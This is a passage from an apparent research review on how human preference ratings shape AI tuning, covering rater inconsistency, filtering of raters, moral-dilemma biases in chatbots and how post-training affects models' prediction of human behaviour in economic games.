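These tests can't detect whether raters interpret "helpful" differently, because a rater who always takes it to mean "informative" will look consistent. Finding such differences requires interviews or statistical comparisons of how different groups answer the same items.

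The damage from non-attitudes depends on how raters choose when they have no opinion. Suppose 70 of 100 raters have real preferences, which favour a short answer over a long one by 55% to 45%, and the other 30 don't care. If those 30 choose at random, the short answer gets 53.5% of the votes and wins. If they pick the long answer 80% of the time because it looks more thorough, the short one gets 44.5% and loses. With β = 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to write either, the tuned model would write the short answer 80% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second. Collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't correct the second result.

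### The same rater, twice

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for people who had scored nearly identical items more than once. Of 683 pairs of scores, 136 (20%) differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale, which the researchers counted as inconsistent. They then examined 44 inconsistent pairs in which the message, answer and model were the same. One person had scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as a reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

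This classification is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers partly defined a non-attitude as an inconsistent score for something nobody could plausibly have a preference about, so all 18 greetings and similar exchanges unsurprisingly counted as non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, which matter most to the researchers' argument.

PRISM's participants also scored several answers side by side, so the same plain greeting might reasonably get 100 next to a garbled reply and 50 next to an equally good one. The different scores may not change how the answers rank, so they may not affect tuning.

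Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, roughly the number you get by pairing the different answers each participant rated for the same opening message. If the pool consists of such pairs, the 56% mostly shows that people liked some answers more than others.

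The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's scores for how harmful various prompts are, from 0 to 100. One researcher judged three pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words, though raters might reasonably disagree about some of them. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Large differences were much rarer for a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives (5%) than for the reactor pair (24%).

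A study designed to repeat questions gives more reliable numbers. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The analysis included 404 people, all of whom passed every attention check and completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the cases appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled.

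On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Someone answering by coin toss would do so about 34% to 38% of the time over six to ten showings of the same case, so most people had real preferences even on the hardest cases. They changed their answers least when nearly all the details favoured one patient.

Keswani and colleagues don't treat every change as an error. Many participants came to rely on fewer details over time, either because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow the others, but can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

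Ordinary chatbot comparisons may be less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a 2026 study of how chatbots use memories of their users, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This fell to 59% when their first preference was only slight. The sample is tiny, but the pattern matches the kidney study, in which close decisions were also the least stable.

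People can give inconsistent answers within minutes if the question changes form. In the 2025 follow-up to PRISM, Kirk and colleagues had participants both score and rank the four models. The two methods produced the same favourite 68.8% of the time, against 25% expected by chance. Some judgements are steadier. When people rated how similar two responses were in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), no repeat rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale.

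In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when their choice is switched. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer.

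This is good evidence that raters' explanations are unreliable, but weaker evidence that their choices are. The page showed one answer without the other, so participants may have forgotten unfamiliar text or not bothered to object. Some gave reasons that fitted their original choice even though they hadn't reported the swap.

### What happens when developers remove inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues next examined how the PluriHarms results would change if developers kept only the more consistent raters. They used a different measure for this. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers calculated for each rater and theme

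$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

The random sets contained as many scores as the theme, and the researchers included only themes in which the rater had scored at least five prompts. A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores varied about as much within a theme as across randomly chosen prompts. The researchers then split the raters at the median.

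The paper reports that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Mean ratings differed by 13.19 points between the consistent and inconsistent halves of the raters. The paper presents this gap as the change in mean ratings after removing the inconsistent half, but if the halves are equal in size, the overall mean would move by only half as much, about 6.6 points.

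The flips come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the five raters came only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. Close verdicts flip easily with panels of five, and the simulation didn't include draws from a random half of the raters, which would have shown how many flips to expect from chance.

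Removing the inconsistent half of the raters also changes which views remain, because it mostly removes lenient raters. Raters with higher inconsistency ratios tended to give lower average harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable judgements tend to be permissive, but the way inconsistency is measured could also produce the correlation.

Suppose that one rater gives every self-harm prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 20. Another gives the mildest prompt in each theme 10 and the worst 90, and would give exactly the same scores a year later. The first rater's ratio is 0. The second's is about 1, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. **The filter may therefore remove people who distinguish carefully between degrees of harm, and keep people who judge by topic.**

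Filtering would also make the pool less representative if inconsistency were more common in some groups. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether race, gender, sexuality, age, education, income, politics or religion predicted the ratio among 97 raters. They found only small effects, none statistically significant at the 5% level.

Women's ratios were an estimated 0.044 higher than men's, which is small, but nearly half the standard deviation between raters. If that estimate is right, a median split would remove roughly 60% of the women and 40% of the men. However, 97 people are too few to rule out a true difference of zero. Weighting the remaining raters could restore the balance of men and women, but not the lenient views that the filter had removed.

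Filters based on agreement with other raters are riskier, because they penalise unusual views directly. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) applied one to ratings of toxic comments. The filter removed 12 Republican-leaning raters, three Democratic-leaning ones and two independents. These counts partly depend on how many people from each group took part.

Dropping items is safer than dropping people, because developers lose little by leaving out greetings and every group stays represented. Repeating some items costs little. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of a $5,000 rating task would add $250. They leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves reward models.

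Tiredness and distress could also change how a person rates. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposed an audit for this but measured no raters. Its planned pilot would score models' answers instead.

### What people say they want and what they reward

A rater may also consistently reward something other than what they say they want. Chen and colleagues tested this with PRISM's participants, who had said before rating any answers how much they valued seven qualities, including factuality, safety, creativity and helpfulness. The researchers chose a measurable text feature as a proxy for each quality, such as the number of cautious phrases for safety. They compared answers to the same message, adjusting for which model wrote them.

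The survey had no question about length, but length had the strongest link to ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher. Refusals and disclaimers lowered scores by 2.14 points per standard deviation. Cautious phrases made almost no difference (0.05 points), although participants had rated the importance of safety at 81 out of 100 on average.

People's priorities barely predicted which features they rewarded. Ranking a quality one standard deviation higher raised the reward for the matching feature by an average of 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08, so the true effect could be zero.

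Much of this gap may come from the features. Counting numbers and names is a poor test of whether an answer is factual, and the count had almost no relation to how factual participants found the answers. Chen and colleagues therefore tried using other participants' perceptions of each model instead, and the figure rose from 0.09 to 0.93 points. People who said they cared about creativity, for instance, tended to give higher scores to models that others found creative. Part of the improvement could come from averaging many people's perceptions, which reduces noise, but the result suggests that people's stated priorities are related to how they rate models.

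Specific requests better predicted how participants rated longer answers. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback on other conversations rewarded length less. But a participant whose preference for short answers was one standard deviation stronger than average still gave longer ones nearly five extra points. Such participants were not necessarily hypocritical, since people also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. PRISM also told its models to stay under 50 words, so even its longer answers were short by ordinary standards, and the preference may not extend to answers that run for pages.

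People's stated preferences also seem to last. When Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants their own 2023 descriptions of how AI should behave, 92% agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences. But recognising an old statement is easier than producing the same one again, and Wu's participants readily accepted choices they had never made.

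## Moral dilemmas: chatbots compared with a US sample

Chatbots can be as inconsistent as raters, and a small change of wording may reverse their advice on moral questions. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares chatbots with people on the same dilemmas, then looks for the source of the differences in the models' training.

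Study 1 put 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four chatbots: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1. Developers have since replaced all four models. The researchers asked the models either to give advice or to answer as a participant would. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that 13 of the 22 were moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and whistleblowing, in which the greater good conflicted with a moral rule. The other nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water during a drought, where people had to choose between self-interest and the greater good.

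With 285 people, the margin of error on any one dilemma is about six percentage points, which is small enough to detect large differences between people and models. Having only 13 dilemmas is a greater limitation, because they can't cover the range of moral problems people bring to chatbots.

### Telling inaction apart from "no"

*Omission bias* is a preference for harm caused by inaction over harm caused by action, even when acting would do no more harm. The models favoured inaction whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule, and they did so more strongly than people. Their preference was therefore not just obedience to moral rules, which is easy to confuse with omission bias because many rules forbid actions.

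Yes-or-no questions create another possible confusion, because "no" often means doing nothing. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the problem with a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call. Extending the example to four questions separates omission bias from a habit of answering "no":

| Question | Someone who puts helping first | Someone who always prefers inaction | Someone who always answers "no" |
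|---|---|---|---|
| You are on the call. Do you leave it to help? | Yes | No | No |
| You are on the call. Do you stay on it? | No | Yes | No |
| You are with your roommate. Do you leave to join the call? | No | No | No |
| You are with your roommate. Do you stay and help? | Yes | Yes | No |

The first two questions describe the same choice, so answering "no" to both is a contradiction. Someone who always prefers inaction avoids this contradiction, but whether they help depends on where they are when the problem arises. A test with only the first and third questions couldn't distinguish the two biases.

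Study 2, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas to separate omission bias from a tendency to answer "no". The models again showed omission bias, and most also tended to answer "no", so their decisions depended on the phrasing of the question. People didn't show this second bias. An earlier preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, identifies GPT-4o as the only model without it.

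Study 3, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers worded the questions two ways, asking either whether to do something or whether not to do it. According to 404 Media, the wording changed how often people recommended the same act by an average of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

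The models were also more altruistic than people in the collective action problems, but this depended on whether altruism required action. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it meant acting. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, for example by quitting a job, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before.

The results fit a mixture of greater altruism and a preference for inaction, which reinforce each other when helping means doing nothing and roughly cancel out when helping means acting. Omission bias alone could explain why the models were more altruistic than people when helping meant doing nothing, but it would also have made them less altruistic than people when helping meant acting.

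### What fine-tuning explains

Study 4 compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot version, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot version showed strong omission and "no" biases, while the base model and Centaur did not. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably arise when developers fine-tune models to be chatbots.

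Further training doesn't always produce these biases, since Centaur lacks them. Centaur learned to predict what participants did, using about 10 million responses from 160 experiments, whereas preference tuning rewards answers that raters like. Still, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) cautions against using language models in place of human participants, so lacking these biases doesn't make Centaur a reliable substitute for people.

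The base model's result is harder to interpret. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models often split their survey answers almost evenly, whatever the question. A model that did the same with moral dilemmas would show neither bias, but only because its answers barely depended on the dilemmas.

Even if fine-tuning caused both biases, they may not have come from the raters. Like other before-and-after comparisons, Study 4 can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of the rest of post-training. The people in these studies also barely had a "no" bias, so if Meta's raters resembled them, the model didn't acquire that bias by copying the raters' moral judgements. It might instead have learned from training on harmful requests that "no" is usually the safe answer, but the study didn't test this.

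Omission bias could more plausibly have come from the raters, since people do have it, and tuning could then have amplified it. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the answer recommending inaction and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. At β = 0.1, the tuned model would recommend inaction about 98% of the time. The raters would have determined the direction of the bias, but the developer's choice of β would explain most of its size. Scoring the answers to both wordings with the reward model would show how much of each bias was present before optimisation.

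Cheung and colleagues conclude more broadly that the intuitions of lay people and developers can be "a bad guide to moral AI". Maier told Dolan that asking people how good a model's responses are is not enough to detect such biases. This is because one rater may see only the question about leaving the call, while another sees only the question about staying on it. Each may reasonably approve a thoughtful answer that amounts to "no" without seeing the contradiction. Showing the same rater both versions might fix this, but recruiting more representative raters wouldn't.

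The study didn't collect ratings of the models' advice, so this lesson is an inference. Maier supports it with other research in which people rated chatbots' advice as slightly more moral and trustworthy than an expert ethicist's. That finding shows people like the advice, but not that they would still like it after seeing both answers.

### The two biases in newer models

When a question ends with "yes or no", a model may favor "no" because of the word itself, because it is printed last, or because it rejects what the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these causes in ten newer models, using 20 established dilemmas. Huang asked whether the model approved or opposed a course of action, reversed the order of "yes" and "no", and in other tests replaced the two words with neutral labels such as A and B.

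The basic measure is the probability that a model supports a course of action when "yes" expresses support, minus the probability when "no" expresses support. A score of zero means the wording makes no difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, scored −0.91, though with fewer usable answers than planned. The word itself accounted for −0.70 and its position for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model showed no clear tendency to reject proposals, so its apparent extreme moral caution was mostly a bias toward the word "no".

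OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had nearly the opposite problem. Without reasoning, it scored only −0.08 on the basic measure, so it would have passed an ordinary test with reversed questions. But when Huang balanced the labels and their order, Luna favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. Letting the models reason moved Sonnet's score 0.70 closer to zero and reduced Luna's preference for affirming to 0.22.

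These effects were largest on dilemmas where the model gave the two options similar numerical ratings, and they disappeared where it clearly favoured one. Huang also let the models state a decision in their own words and had other models classify the replies. About 97.5% of the replies committed to one option, and the decisions agreed well with the numerical ratings (a median correlation of 0.87). The models therefore had fairly stable preferences that the yes-or-no format obscured. This is reassuring for people who ask chatbots for advice in ordinary conversation, although the free-text test didn't check whether rewording the question would change the advice.

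*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger test of omission bias, with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car, and it is suffering. In the first version, a friend who can kill it humanely is waiting for your instruction, and the question is whether you will have the friend kill it. In the second, the friend is about to kill it unless you intervene, and the question is whether you will stop the friend. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer "yes" and then "no". Answering "no" both times means doing nothing both times, which leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second.

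The table gives the percentage of pairs in which selected models answered each way:

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 8.7 | 85.3 |

A model that answered at random would say "no" to both questions in 25% of pairs and "yes" to both in another 25%. Gemma said "no" to both in 55% of pairs and "yes" to both in 0.9%, so it leaned strongly towards "no". GPT-4o had few inconsistencies, and they were about equally common in each direction. Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned towards acting.

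However, inaction is always the "no" answer in this test, as in the first and third roommate questions. Sonnet's 17.9% could reflect the bias toward the word "no" that Huang measured and have little to do with inaction. GPT-4o's low figure also fits this explanation, since GPT-4o was the exception to the "no" bias in Cheung and colleagues' earlier preprint. The two biases would be easier to separate if Lee and colleagues had also asked whether you will let the friend proceed.

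The researchers didn't test people, so their figures can't show whether models are more biased than people. They also chose scenarios on which AI personas representing different ethical theories disagreed, so the percentages describe unusually contentious cases. Across eight models, the answers were "no" to both in 30% of the chosen pairs, compared with 17% in a random sample from the full pool.

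Prompts could change the results greatly. Asking the eight models to think step by step lowered their average rate of answering "no" to both from 30% to 14%, but raised the rate of "yes" to both from 6% to 14%. Asking them to imagine the reversed situation before answering raised the rate of "no" to both to 57%. A bias that varies this much with instructions can't be a fixed moral outlook that the models acquired from their raters.

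### Stronger preferences about whom to save

Models also tended to exaggerate human judgements in tests based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which volunteers decided whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes failed. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave similar scenarios to four models, including GPT-4. Their priorities broadly agreed with people's, for example in saving humans before pets, but the models tended to be more uncompromising. bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the comparison to 52 models.

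Both studies measured how much a characteristic changes the chance of survival, averaged over the other details of the scenarios. A value of 0.6 for humans over pets could mean that humans survive 80% of the time and pets 20%. These are approximate values for people and for the GPT-4 family:

| Preference | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
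| People obeying the law over those breaking it | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fit people over unfit people | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The human figures combine the choices of many people who disagree. One volunteer may always save humans and another may choose differently, so an individual could be as uncompromising as GPT-4. GPT-4 fails to reproduce the division of opinion, as text-davinci-003 did when answering Pew's polls. Preference tuning with a low β could cause this failure even if none of the raters were extreme.

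Some of the models' preferences were weaker than people's, or reversed, rather than exaggerated. People strongly favoured the young over the elderly (0.5), while the GPT-4o models did so only weakly (0.2). Claude 3 Opus favoured passengers over pedestrians and people of lower social status over those of higher status, the reverse of the human preferences. Newer models weren't reliably closer to people. Across all nine preferences combined, the GPT-4 models were 0.6 to 0.8 away from the human results, while most of the later GPT-4o family were 0.9 to 1.0 away.

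Some of these apparent preferences may come from how the researchers presented the options. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, first reproduced Takemoto's results for a small Llama 2 chatbot, then changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" in the same scenarios. Almost all of the model's preferences reversed, and it nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer.

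Oh and Demberg also found that the 2024 scenarios did not distribute the characteristics evenly between the two case labels. If young people die more often in Case 1, for instance, a model that tends to answer "Case 1" will seem to prefer saving the elderly. When they balanced the scenarios, some models chose more or less at random on several characteristics.

The reversal came from a model with only 7 billion parameters, and larger models may have steadier preferences. But Oh and Demberg report that small changes to the prompt shifted preferences in every model they tested. The 2025 comparison kept the prompts and general method of the 2024 study, so the exact distances it reports from human judgement deserve little weight. GPT-4's strongest preferences are more credible because its results were consistent across several versions, but only a test with balanced scenarios and swapped labels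 could confirm them.

Oh and Demberg's replication also excludes invalid answers, which made up about 20% of the Llama 2 chatbot's answers. These were typically invalid because the chatbot said it couldn't choose between the two cases. Oh and Demberg consider this a good response in principle, but the results describe only the model's forced choices.

### What models call right, predict and choose

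A chatbot's moral answers may differ from people's behaviour even if it can predict that behaviour well. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (April 2026) examined this with stories about someone who witnesses a crime. The researchers varied the seriousness of the crime and the witness's relationship to the offender, from stranger to family member. They asked six models whether reporting the crime is right, whether people report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?"

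On average, the models answered that reporting was right and that they would report in more than 90% of cases each, but predicted that people would report in only about half. In one story, a best friend breaks into a house to steal valuables. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the friend was right, but predicted that loyalty would stop people from doing it. "Yes" meant reporting in all three questions, so a habit of answering "yes" or "no" can't explain the gap.

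The models predicted less reporting when the offender was a friend or relative, as earlier research on human witnesses would suggest. But the study didn't establish how accurate those predictions were. Four annotators judged whether someone *should* report the crime in 80 of the scenarios, so their answers can't test predictions about what people actually do.

The researchers suggest that post-training may push models' decisions towards what is right in principle. Their evidence comes from four post-trained OLMo models, whose average predictions of how often people report ranged from 11% to 78%. Because the comparison included no base model, the results can't show whether post-training created the gap, and they provide even less evidence about raters.

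A person can also believe that reporting a friend is right and expect most people not to do it, so the gap isn't necessarily a fault. The models' own "decisions" are harder to interpret, because a chatbot has no friend to betray and loses nothing by reporting one. Someone using a model to forecast behaviour should ask it what people would do, not what it would do itself. This distinction also matters in economic games.

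### Whether to match human judgement or improve on it

Cheung and colleagues use two standards to identify bias. They compare the models' omission bias with people's. The "no" bias also makes the models' advice inconsistent, which can be detected without a human sample, since advice to leave the call and advice to stay on it can't both be right.

The right standard depends partly on the model's purpose. A model that stands in for research participants should show as much omission bias as people do, and the chatbots in Study 1 failed this standard because they showed more. For a model that gives advice, matching people may not be enough. If omission bias is an error, a chatbot exactly as biased as the US sample would still sometimes recommend the more harmful option.

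People with different moral views disagree about whether it is an error. Someone who believes in interfering as little as possible could answer "no" to both deer questions without contradiction, because asking a friend to kill an animal and stopping the friend are different acts. Others would object that the deer suffers just as much either way. Lee and colleagues say their measure doesn't imply that either action or inaction is morally better. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, challenge the more general assumption that removing human biases from a model improves its decisions.

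The Moral Machine shows why a close match with people may be undesirable. On average, people preferred to save fit people (0.2) and people of higher social status (0.3). As bin Ahmad and Takemoto note, Germany's ethics code for automated driving calls for equal treatment regardless of demographic factors. A model that ignored fitness and status would follow the code more closely but would get a worse score for matching human judgement.

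Improving on human judgement also requires someone to decide what counts as an improvement, and the answer may vary between cultures. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* warns that models that give loyalty little weight may be following a standard that only some cultures share, since duties to family and friends matter more in some societies than in others. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, describes a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimated those of other countries. A representative sample of Americans can't settle what a chatbot should advise elsewhere. Consistency tests are useful anywhere because they reveal contradictions without assuming a particular moral view, but they don't show which of the contradictory answers is right.

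## Strategic games: predicting what people do rather than what they approve of

Predictions about behaviour are easier to check in economic games than in stories about reporting a friend, because experimenters have recorded what people chose. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (March 2026) used such records in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They argue that tuning teaches models the fair and cooperative behaviour that raters approve of, while people in games also bluff and retaliate. If so, post-trained models should predict people's choices less accurately than their base models.

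The researchers paired 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers and had them predict 10,050 human decisions in four kinds of game. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller take turns proposing a price. In persuasion, a seller tries to convince a buyer that a product is worth its fixed price. The data for these three games come from *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), in which people played against language models.

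In the fourth kind, repeated matrix games, two players choose at the same time in each of ten rounds. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The other was the battle of the sexes, where the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.

### Predicting one bargaining decision

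In one version of the bargaining game, Alice and Bob have $10,000 to split, and each round of delay cuts the value of a deal to both of them by 10%. Alice makes the offers in odd rounds and Bob in even ones. If the game has no known last round, perfectly rational players agree at once, and Alice keeps the share

$$p^* = \frac{1-\delta_B}{1-\delta_A\,\delta_B}$$

where $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the fractions of value that Alice and Bob retain after each round. Here both are 0.9, so Alice keeps 0.1/0.19, or 52.6%, and offers Bob $4,737. Bob gains nothing by refusing. He would make the next offer and keep $5,263, but the delay would reduce its value to $4,737.

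Now suppose Alice opened by offering Bob only $2,000. Bob refused and asked for half, and Alice refused that. In round 3 she offers him $4,800. In theory, the earlier rounds are irrelevant and Bob should accept, because $4,800 is more than he can expect from waiting. A real person might still resent the first offer and refuse.

The researchers gave each model the rules and the history in a prompt that ended where the decision would come next. As in OpinionQA, they counted only the words that answered the question and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 100%, so 60% for "accept" and 30% for "reject" became a 67% chance of acceptance. They then calculated the correlation between each model's probabilities and what people did. In each pair, the model with the higher correlation counted as the better predictor.

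A model scores higher on this measure when it gives higher probabilities to the offers people accepted than to those they refused. The measure doesn't test whether the model predicts the overall acceptance rate accurately, since lowering every prediction by 20 points would leave the correlation unchanged.

### How often the base models won

The base models won 213 of 235 comparisons:

| Game | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
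|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |

The 120 pairs and four kinds of game allowed 480 comparisons. The researchers dropped those in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on the decision words, or neither model's correlation reached 0.3. With no filters, the base models still won 380 to 100, so their lead doesn't depend on the filters, though the filters raised it from about 4 to 1 to nearly 10 to 1. The pairs are also not fully independent, since 32 of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

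In bargaining, even the best correlations between predictions and people's choices were only about 0.45, so the predictions accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in those choices. In the matrix games, the typical gap between base and post-trained models was only about 0.04 for the smallest models and 0.11 for the largest.

Prompt format could have favoured one kind of model, so the researchers tried 14 versions. Some asked the model to predict a participant's decision or to play a selfish or emotional person, and one swapped the order of "accept" and "reject". Four versions left too few usable pairs, mostly because base models need a structured ending to complete. With an ending such as "Answer:", the probability assigned to decision words fell from about 90% to below 10%. In the versions that worked, the base models still did better.

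### Where the post-trained models won

The result reversed in simpler settings, where the post-trained models predicted people's choices better. They won 57 comparisons to 14 on 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, and 62 to 28 on 1,001 choices between two lotteries, which involved no opponent. They also did better in the first round of the long games, winning 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, though only the bargaining lead was statistically significant. From the second round on, the base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

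Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart conclude that post-training gives models a normative bias. This bias improves predictions when people play roughly as game theory prescribes, but worsens them when people respond to how others have treated them. In the one-shot games, people's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Post-trained models followed the equilibrium more closely than base models did, with an average correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.28. The cases where post-trained models predicted people better also show that post-training hadn't simply damaged their ability to do so.

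Shapira and colleagues provide independent evidence that history matters to people in these games. People let the opening offer influence the final deal far more than language models did. When a model made the first offer to a person, the correlation between that offer and the model's final payoff was 0.63, but the correlation was only 0.18 when a person made the first offer to a model.

However, the one-shot result is less reliable than its ratio suggests. In the paper's detailed results, every model's correlation with people's choices in these games was between −0.13 and 0.16, so neither kind of model predicted them well. The filter used for the long games would have removed every pair from the one-shot games.

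The lottery correlations are much stronger, often above 0.6, but the reversal doesn't hold for every model family. The base model did better in 12 of the 16 Qwen pairs with at least 7 billion parameters. If post-training moves models towards normative theory, and that theory describes how people choose between lotteries, post-training should have helped these models too.

"Normative" also has two meanings here, what game theory prescribes and what people approve of, and they can conflict. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is to defect, but raters would probably approve of cooperating. If approval were driving the change, post-trained models should move away from the equilibrium in games like this one. Their closer match to the equilibrium across the one-shot games may instead come from training on correct answers to textbook problems.

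### Other explanations for the base models' lead

By round 6 of a repeated game, the prompt shows the person's five earlier choices. Someone who has defected four times in a row will probably defect again, and a model can predict this without understanding retaliation, just by continuing the pattern, as base models are trained to do. The researchers do not settle which features of the longer games give base models their advantage.

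The people were also playing against language models, which limits what the study shows about how people treat each other. The bargaining, persuasion and negotiation players weren't told that their opponents were models, and saw only a name. The matrix-game players knew they might face a person or a machine, and their opponents used strategies derived from GPT-4. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection, even when the other player cooperated in every later round. People may retaliate more against such an opponent than against a forgiving human. This doesn't explain why base models predicted the players better, since both models in a pair were given the same history.

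Tuning also sharpens a model's probabilities, as the formula for the optimum shows. If nearly every prediction is close to 0 or 1, the model no longer distinguishes a likely acceptance from a near-certain one, which tends to lower the correlation. But sharpening would rarely turn a clearly positive correlation into a clearly negative one. In bargaining, Llama 3 70B's correlation fell from 0.35 before post-training to −0.36 after it, meaning the post-trained version tended to give higher probabilities of acceptance to the offers that people refused.

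*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) offers a different account of the reversals. It tested how well models predict the percentage of people who give each answer, using 20 datasets that include survey opinions, moral dilemmas and risky choices. A score of 0 means a model did no better than assuming an even split, and 100 is a perfect match. In 13 pairs of models, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. This benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and post-training lowered the score on the most divisive questions.

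Post-trained models may therefore have won on lotteries and in first rounds because people agreed more in those cases, whether or not they were following a norm. Sorting the decisions by how evenly people split would help separate the two explanations.

Hu and colleagues also found that post-trained models predicted much better when researchers used the percentages the models wrote out instead of their token probabilities. With written percentages, the post-trained version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 27.6, while the base model scored 13.3 with token probabilities. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart used token probabilities for both base and post-trained models, so they may have underestimated how well post-trained models can predict what people do.

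Even if post-training does cause the loss, some part of it other than raters' approval may be responsible, as with other before-and-after comparisons. In bargaining, Mistral 7B's correlation fell from 0.43 to below 0.1 after post-training, although its makers describe no RLHF stage.

### Beyond games

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison across a much wider range of behaviour. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments on topics such as memory, word recognition, reasoning and risky choice. The dataset includes some of the same matrix games, so the two studies are not fully independent.

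Each model's penalty was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the response a person actually made. Post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families did worse than their base models in almost every comparison. The declines were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. Using the post-trained models' own chat format made their predictions even worse.

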